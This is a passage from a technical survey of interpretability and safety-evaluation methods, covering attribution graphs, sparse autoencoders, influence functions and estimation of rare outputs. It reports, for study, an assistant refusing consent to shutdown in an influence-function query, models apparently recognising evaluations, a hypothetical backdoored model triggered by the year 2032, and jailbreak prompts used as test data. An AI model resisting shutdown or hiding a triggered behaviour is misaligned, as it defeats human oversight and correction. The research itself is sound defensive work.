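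Pruning removes more of the explanation. The table shows its effect on the graph for another prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Discarded nodes count as errors in the table.

| Share of influence the pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These scores do not measure whether the replacement model reaches its answers in the same way as the original. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with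 a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the models diverged considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse on this test, so reducing the reconstruction error does not necessarily make the explanation more faithful.

The cross-layer transcoder's short paths may be one reason it is unfaithful to the original model. In the analogy about capitals, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so that exchange disappeared from the graph. If the exchange does happen in the original model, the simpler graph is wrong, even though it is easier to read.

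Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The failures had several causes.

**Attention.** The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". For the same reason, the graph does not show how Haiku chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question. Explaining attention would require examining pairs of features, one from each of two tokens. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, that is up to about 55,000 pairs for two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training replacements for the attention layers as well.

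One prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. Safety testers often use disguised requests, and the transcoder is likely to be least accurate on such unusual text.

**Inactive features.** Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default and suppressed by familiar names. Haiku may invent an answer because these features are off, but the graph leaves them out in that case because it includes only active features. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

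**Divided concepts.** Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts. A mechanism found on one prompt may therefore seem absent from another only because different features represent it there.

Haiku's poetry shows why a missing feature is hard to interpret. Before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were active at the line break. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

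For this reason Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method to audit a model for safety. They say there is a significant chance that it would miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding no problem should only slightly lower the estimate of the danger.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Other researchers doubted that the features were useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe on a practical problem, detecting prompts in which a user intends harm. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

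The researchers fitted the classifiers to 4,046 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to perform better on the new prompts, because it would be less likely to fit coincidental patterns.

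Instead, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 means that it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Classifiers using a single feature did worse. Those using five or more came close to the linear probe on familiar data but did worse than it on the new prompts.

Part of the loss came from reconstruction error. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored lower than one on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the new prompts. Checks on familiar data alone would therefore have missed most of the effect of this error.

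The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. On balance, Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also thought that related techniques, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon.

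Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered a wider range of classification tasks. Simple methods matched the autoencoders even at finding misleading patterns in a dataset. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that early advantages for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative method. They do not rule out other uses. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

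Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the classification test could not settle whether the features were good. He argued that the test also assumes a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few understandable concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better classifiers. He thought it fairer to let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier should ignore.

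Marks's example was a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers had used interpretable features to remove that reliance without data labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision did not rest on one experiment. Several applications had failed, the features had many known defects, and the successes were mostly narrow. If autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not have been so hard.

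The two sides agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Marks agreed that researchers who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should change their minds. He had always seen the technique as an elaborate way to sort activations into groups. Smith and colleagues still expected it to help explore puzzling behaviour.

Lindsey and colleagues also used features this way, so the negative results do not refute the Dallas experiment. The results do suggest that a linear probe takes fewer resources and is probably more accurate when testers know what they are looking for and have labelled examples, and that features are more useful for finding intermediate steps that nobody thought to label.

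In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations they had generated from known features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but the result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. The reconstruction figures for Haiku therefore cannot establish that its features are the right ones. Interventions such as the swap from Texas to California are better evidence, but they cover only the features that someone has tested.

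### Reading words from activations

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for computing attribution graphs on popular open models. The library works with already-trained transcoders, so analysts no longer have to train every replacement model themselves. Users can also change features and observe the effect on the model's output.

A newer technique needs no transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later in the text. For each layer they compute

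J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h,

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h(final) is the residual stream at the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions in each prompt, and the effects on all later positions. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last step, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

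The lens in effect replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix, so it is a far cruder stand-in than a transcoder. Computing J takes about one backward pass per prompt for each number in the residual stream, or a few million passes in total for a stream of several thousand numbers. Reading an activation then takes very little computation.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, it showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code or identified a protein's function from its sequence. The researchers could also swap two of these words inside an activation and continue running the model, an intervention test like the one for Texas and California. When they suppressed this kind of representation, the model still wrote fluently but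 struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Averaging over many contexts helps separate what an activation tends to make the model say from its role in one sentence. But an activation that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others can average out to nothing. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that most of the model's features lie outside the set of representations the lens can read, so if a worrying word is missing from a reading, that is weak evidence that the model is not using the concept.

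## Influence functions in a 52-billion-parameter model: tracing behaviour to training data

Circuit tracing can show how a trained model computes an answer, but not which training documents led it to compute it that way. Fletcher and Hinde suggested in 1996 that a poor letter map could point to better training examples. Training-data attribution instead estimates how much each example the model was trained on contributed to a particular output.

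The direct way to measure a training document's contribution to a model's outputs is to leave it out, train the model again and compare the outputs. For a large language model, that means repeating training for every document. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the difference without retraining. Until 2023, the largest network analysed this way had 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to four research models at Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion weights.

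### Giving one document more weight

Suppose a document z counted slightly more during training. The influence function estimates how fast an output measure f would change as a result:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The first factor, ∇f, is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the model's weights. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability of a given answer to a given prompt, a pair they call a query. The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the model's loss on the document. The loss is low when the model predicts the document's tokens well. The minus sign reverses this gradient, giving the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights.

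H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which describes how quickly the gradient of the loss on the whole training set changes as the weights move. Multiplying the push by the inverse of H gives the resulting change in the weights. Weights that strongly affect the loss on the rest of the data move less.

Suppose a document pushes two weights equally hard, and the curvature is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The first weight moves by 0.01 and the second by 1. If the log-probability of the answer rises at rate 5 with the first weight and 0.1 with the second, the influence is 5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Multiplying the two gradients without accounting for curvature would give 5 + 0.1 = 5.1, and nearly all of that would come from the first weight, which moves very little.

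### Two small tables in place of a huge one

A single 4096 × 4096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. Its curvature matrix has a row and a column for each weight, so it has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take over 1,100 terabytes, and the influence calculation also requires its inverse.

Earlier researchers avoided storing the matrix by solving for the product of ∇f and H⁻¹ step by step. The usual solver, LiSSA, can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

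Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It relies on the structure of the gradient. For one token, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input activation a and a gradient s at the layer's output. The curvature entries are therefore averages of products of two activations and two output gradients, and the Kronecker factorisation splits each average in two:

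average of (aᵢaₖ · sⱼsₗ) ≈ average of (aᵢaₖ) × average of (sⱼsₗ)

The averages on the right form two 4096 × 4096 matrices with about 3.4 × 10⁷ entries in total, roughly eight million times fewer than the full matrix. Inverting these two matrices also gives the inverse of the full one.

The split is exact only if the activations are independent of the output gradients. Suppose a and s are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the rest. The average of a²s² is 8, but the average of a² times the average of s² is 2 × 2 = 4. The method also treats different layers as independent, and it fits the two tables as if the tokens in a passage were independent.

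EK-FAC partly corrects these errors. It uses the two tables to choose a set of directions, then measures the curvature along each direction from actual gradients. In the example with a single weight, this gives the correct value of 8. Storing the measurements takes a third table of the same size, which brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁷ entries, or three for each weight. EK-FAC still leaves out interactions between the chosen directions.

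Grosse and colleagues also had to make other simplifications. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and added a small constant, the damping, so that nearly flat directions would not produce enormous movements. They analysed only the MLP weights. For the 52-billion-weight model, they also split each of the first two tables into two blocks and ignored the interactions between blocks. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a similar shortcut on a model with 124 million weights, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those from full EK-FAC. Even with such savings, the study had to estimate about 320 billion curvature numbers for a model with 35 billion weights.

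### Searching the training data

Once the curvature is approximated, the slowest step is computing a gradient for every training document. Doing this for the whole corpus would take as much computation as the original training, and a naive search would repeat it for each query.

Grosse and colleagues first tried filtering the training data with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that favours passages sharing rare words with the query, and kept the 10,000 highest-scoring passages. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) offers some justification for this. In a model that learns only word frequencies, the influence of one document on another is approximately their TF-IDF similarity. But the filter would discard a passage that shares an idea with the query and hardly any words, even though a large model may learn from it. *Scalable Multi-Stage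 Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) selects candidates by similarity of meaning instead.

A document's gradient is the same for every query, so they also saved computation by calculating it once and comparing it with many queries. To hold hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each gradient matrix to rank 32, which for a 4096 × 4096 matrix means storing about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The compression hardly changed the scores. They scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. This was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some more influential passages than those they found.

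### What the estimate approximates

The formula assumes that training ends at a single best set of weights, but large networks have many equally good solutions, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions for neural networks are often a poor match for the results of retraining, but a much better match for a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

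To compute the PBRF, a researcher starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights to fit the chosen document slightly better, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the other training data and for moving the weights far. This measures the finished model's response to a small adjustment. Retraining can change the model much more, because a document seen early may affect what the model learns from everything after it. For example, the estimate cannot capture the formation of a new circuit, which requires several weight matrices to change together.

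Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much computation. They used small networks trained on tables of numbers and simple images, and a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, took at most a tenth of the computing time, and was more accurate than multiplying the gradients directly. They did not check the 52-billion-weight model's scores this way, and they left open how well the PBRF reflects real training.

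### Abstraction and word order

In one query, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and refuses to consent, saying it would like to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to abandon a ship's computer, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

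Other queries showed the same trend. For a search algorithm written with meaningless variable names, the most influential passage for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while the most influential passages for the largest model included the same algorithm in another programming language. In the smallest model, English passages that influenced an English query had almost no effect on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their effect grew with model size.

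These examples are suggestive, but the researchers selected them. They left out passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens, though they did not know whether those scores were errors. For some queries, they showed the third- or fourth-ranked passage. Paid readers found most of the top passages relevant to the queries, but a passage can be relevant without having caused the answer. In a more objective check using six famous quotations that the model could complete, the top passages always contained the quotation, so the method can at least find clear cases of memorisation.

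The result on word order came from a controlled test. The query was an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, with the name as the answer. Training sentences that gave the country before the name had a high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that began with the name had much less influence. Deleting the reference to the presidency from these sentences made no difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Training text also had much less influence on an English-to-Mandarin query when the Mandarin translation came before the English sentence.

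Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to represent words it is about to predict, so learning about a name in one role does not update how the model represents it in the other. They caution that full training might still connect the two representations in ways that a local estimate cannot capture.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

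Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They blamed errors in the curvature calculation, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and a more basic problem: a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

The standard test of an attribution method is now the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers train separate models on many random subsets of the data and record each model's output on a test example. They predict each output by adding up the scores that the attribution method gives the documents in that model's subset. They then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the test examples. A score of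 1 means the method ranks the models' outputs correctly for every test example.

By this measure, better curvature estimates help. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. They call the combination ASTRA. Suppose the true curvature is 0.01 along some direction and 1 along the steepest. An ordinary solver removes 1% of the remaining error along the first direction at each step, so it needs about 460 steps to get within 1% of the answer. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature there as 0.02, dividing each step by this estimate halves the remaining error, so the solver needs only seven steps.

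ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged over several trained models. For a network with convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Scores like these are useful for ranking documents, but the rankings can still contain many mistakes.

Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in training rather than from the data. Two training runs on identical documents produce different models if their starting weights or the order of the documents differ. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fixed both and computed the influence exactly, by working backwards through every step of training instead of assuming that training reaches a best set of weights. When they left out random 1% subsets of the data and retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses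 was 0.96 for a small image network, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a 2-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

These results suggest that many of the earlier failures came more from approximation error than from the idea of influence itself. They do not fully answer Li and colleagues' criticism, because predicting the loss on a test example still falls short of predicting behaviour.

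MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures need modification to meet this condition. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the exact calculation for one query takes about as much computation as training the model, but it then gives predictions for every possible subset of the data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that a quantity the calculation carries backwards grows over a full training run until it overflows.

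Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation:

- *LoRIF* (2026) stores a compressed gradient for each training example, so that later queries need not recompute it. For a 256 × 256 gradient, the simplest version of this compression stores 512 numbers instead of 65,536.
- *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model to represent documents in a way that predicts their influence. In tests with 100 retrained subsets per dataset, it beat a competitive gradient method on all four datasets for a language model with half a billion weights.
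- *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) does without the curvature matrix. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, however, both this method and EK-FAC picked out poor examples from a set of 400, and repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes changed its results.

Retraining tests take a lot of computation even for small models. The one in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used a quicker check on a model with 8 billion weights. It trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked document and measured whether the query became more likely. This check can show that training on the document makes the query more likely, but not how the model would have behaved without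 the document.

### Choosing data to inspect or remove

A developer who has found a fault can use these methods to decide which training documents to read first. These documents may include mislabelled examples, deliberately planted text or a type of document that nobody expected to matter. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), for example, used EK-FAC to trace harmful answers to training data.

Removing the listed documents works best when only a few of them cause the problem. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested this with planted errors, such as training examples that replaced Italy with Canada. The researchers removed the ten top-ranked examples for each affected subject and retrained the model. It then gave false answers less often than when simpler methods chose the examples to remove.

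Most behaviour in the models that Grosse and colleagues studied came from many documents. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages (100,000 in a scan of 10 million) accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Duplicates make removal even harder, because deleting one copy of a document may change nothing while another remains. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundancy in the training data makes attribution less accurate.

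A developer should use the ranking of training examples to decide what to inspect, then confirm any repair by retraining, or at least fine-tuning, without the suspect data. The original study covered only pretraining on general text, so it can show where a model could have picked up an answer but not why the finished assistant gives that answer rather than another.

Like attribution patching, the method cannot find a fault that testers have not triggered. An innocent-looking list of influential passages is also weak evidence that a behaviour is harmless. The passages that most influenced the shutdown answer suggested that the model was imitating stories, and Grosse and colleagues considered this the simpler explanation. They could not rule out that the model had learned to plan, because if it had, the influence might be spread over so many documents that none would reach the top of the list.

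## Estimating average and rare outputs from a network's weights

Some faults are too rare for testers to trigger, so attribution patching and influence functions cannot help explain them. A fault that happens once in a million uses will probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will happen about 100 times in 100 million uses.

A network that fails on a share p of inputs passes 10,000 random tests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So passing all 10,000 tests rules out only failure rates above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still cause about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Ruling out rates above one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

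Measuring a small failure rate p takes even more runs. With N runs, the typical error is about √(p/N), so measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ runs. If p is below 1/N, sampling is less accurate on average than guessing zero without running the network.

Researchers have tried two ways around this limit. One extrapolates from the most worrying test results to a much larger number of uses, and the other relies on the network's activations or weights.

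### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same query can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but a tester can tell them apart by measuring those probabilities. For one exact wording of an answer, the tester only has to multiply the model's probabilities for the successive tokens. For a broader behaviour, the tester has to sample many answers to each query.

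The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among n queries.

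Suppose that in a test of several thousand queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points gives the last three rows of this table.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
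| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

In this example, the test would probably produce no harmful answers, yet the worst of a million queries is forecast to produce a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second measured value were one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the last row would be 1.2%, about five times lower.

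Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries. They forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times more queries than they had tested. Forecasts over that range can help a developer decide which failures to fix or monitor before a large release.

The line is valid only if later queries come from the same population as the test queries. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Every ordinary test query might have an elicitation probability near zero, so extending the line would not reveal the problem. Hilton argues that methods that examine the model's internals are more promising for such cases.

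### Searching for the rare output

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They tried to estimate how often small transformers with one to four layers would give a particular token the highest score on inputs from a known distribution.

Importance sampling, the first approach, makes the rare output more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose the output occurs for one input in a million. If the researcher samples the inputs that produce it 10,000 times more often, it appears in about 1% of runs. Each appearance is weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. With 10,000 runs, the output appears about 100 times. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs to produce as many appearances. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens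 that make the target output more likely.

In the second approach, activation extrapolation, the researcher records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often this distribution would produce the target. For example, suppose the target token's score is on average 10 points below the highest score among the other tokens, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the target has the highest score about three times in ten million. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, this happens almost ten times as often.

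Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. If the trigger is a long password, following the gradient may never lead to it, and then the estimate will be close to zero. Activation extrapolation does not have to find the trigger, but it assumes that the fitted distribution is correct far beyond the observed values. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would require new methods.

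### The average output of one ReLU unit

In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method calculates an approximate average output directly from the network's weights, without running the network on any inputs.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Each network has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n units. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, as in a network before training. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The calculation is for a single network with known weights, so only the inputs vary.

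For a single ReLU unit, the average has an exact formula. A weighted sum of independent normal inputs is itself normal. If its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is σ, the unit outputs zero half the time, and its average output is

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

With two inputs and weights of 3 and 4, σ is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is 1.99. Sampling would take about 85,000 runs to estimate this with a typical error of 0.01.

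### Carrying a distribution through the layers

The second layer is harder to analyze because its inputs are the outputs of ReLU units and no longer follow a normal distribution. These inputs also depend on one another, since units in the first layer share inputs.

Both problems appear in the earlier example y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose x is standard normal and y feeds another unit that computes max(0, y − 1). To estimate this unit's average output, an analyst can describe the distribution of y using cumulants.

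The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three variables' deviations from their means. If all three are the same variable, it measures how lopsided that variable's distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so a list of cumulants is a normal approximation plus corrections. The table shows how the estimate improves as the list grows.

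| What the calculation includes | Estimated average of max(0, y − 1) |
|---|---|
| Means and variances of the two units | 0.238 |
| Their covariance as well | 0.153 |
| The third cumulant of y as well | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The first estimate is too high because it treats the two units as independent, although one is always off when the other is on. The third cumulant corrects for the long upper tail of y.

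In a wide network, the cumulants themselves also require approximation. Wu and colleagues replace the activation function with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. For a standard normal input z, the first terms for a ReLU are

max(0, z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

This turns the covariance between two units' outputs into a simple sum. If their inputs are standard normal with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

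0.25c + 0.0796c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

For c = 0.1, the first two terms are correct to within 0.003%. For c = 1, which corresponds to a unit's variance, they give 0.330 instead of 0.341. In a wide random network, the inputs to two different units typically have a covariance of around 1/√n, so the later terms hardly matter. But the error in each unit's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider.

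Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the cumulants that involve the same unit more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function. In some versions of the method, they also track a single number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When they left out both corrections, the error no longer fell as width increased.

The full procedure, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

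1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
3. Multiply by the weights to get the cumulants of the next layer's sums. This step adds no new error, because a cumulant of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum of cumulants.
4. Use the Hermite expansion to estimate the cumulants after the activation function, and drop the terms that matter least.
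5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each hidden layer, apply the output weights, and report the means.

The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. With 256 units, there are about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, counting every ordering separately. From the third order up, Wu and colleagues can store the highest-order list as products of smaller tables, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

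### Speed compared with sampling

Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of ε². For a network of width n and fixed depth, each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is on the order of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation can reach an error of the same order in about n/ε² operations. For a width of 1,000 and a target mean squared error of 10⁻⁶, that is about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

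The proof has several conditions:

- The depth stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent and normal, and the error is an average over networks with such weights.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that the proof can be extended to cover it.
- The target squared error is at most on the order of 1/n², but does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. For larger targets, they proved only that the method matches sampling.

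This kind of result applies to sufficiently wide networks but doesn't establish how wide they must be, so the researchers also tested the method on ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer. For each network, they used the average of about 17 billion runs as the reference, and they compared errors at equal numbers of FLOPs.

For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling. With four hidden layers, it was typically 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases more than 100 times. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

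These gains are in FLOPs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often took longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

The gains were larger for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need about six million runs, roughly 1,100 times as many, for the same accuracy. Cumulant propagation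 outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,700.

However, the input rarely crosses this threshold because it is a sum of many small contributions and has a nearly normal distribution. A few cumulants describe the tail of such a distribution well, but a rare failure in a deployed model may depend on one specific combination of circumstances.

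### Why trained networks are harder

Training can create dependencies that a short list of cumulants omits. Take three variables that are each +1 or −1. The first two are independent coin tosses, and the third is their product. All the means and covariances are 0, so a method that stops at the second order treats the three as independent and estimates the probability that all of them are +1 as 1/8. The true probability is 1/4, because the third is always +1 when the other two are. A method that included the third-order cumulant would detect this dependence. But if there are ten variables, and the tenth is the product of nine independent coin tosses, all the joint cumulants below the tenth order are zero, and a table of tenth-order cumulants would be far too large for a wide network.

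Such a coincidence is very unlikely among random weights, but training might produce one if doing so lowers the loss. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator for a trained network would need "advice" about which higher-order cumulants to track, updated slightly after each training step. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as partly structured and partly random, but they have not worked out how to do this.

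They also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This is possible because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect it was less efficient because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the imitating network stops being random as it learns. If the approach can be made to work, training could penalise a dangerous event that never appeared in the training data.

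The method also requires inputs with a known mathematical distribution, which nobody has for photographs or for the questions people ask a chatbot. Its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, so doubling the number of layers could make it eight times larger when K is 3. They do not know whether any such method can match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the target error is very small.

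The method therefore cannot yet help decide whether to release a trained model. The argument for pursuing it depends on a more general conjecture.

### The matching sampling principle

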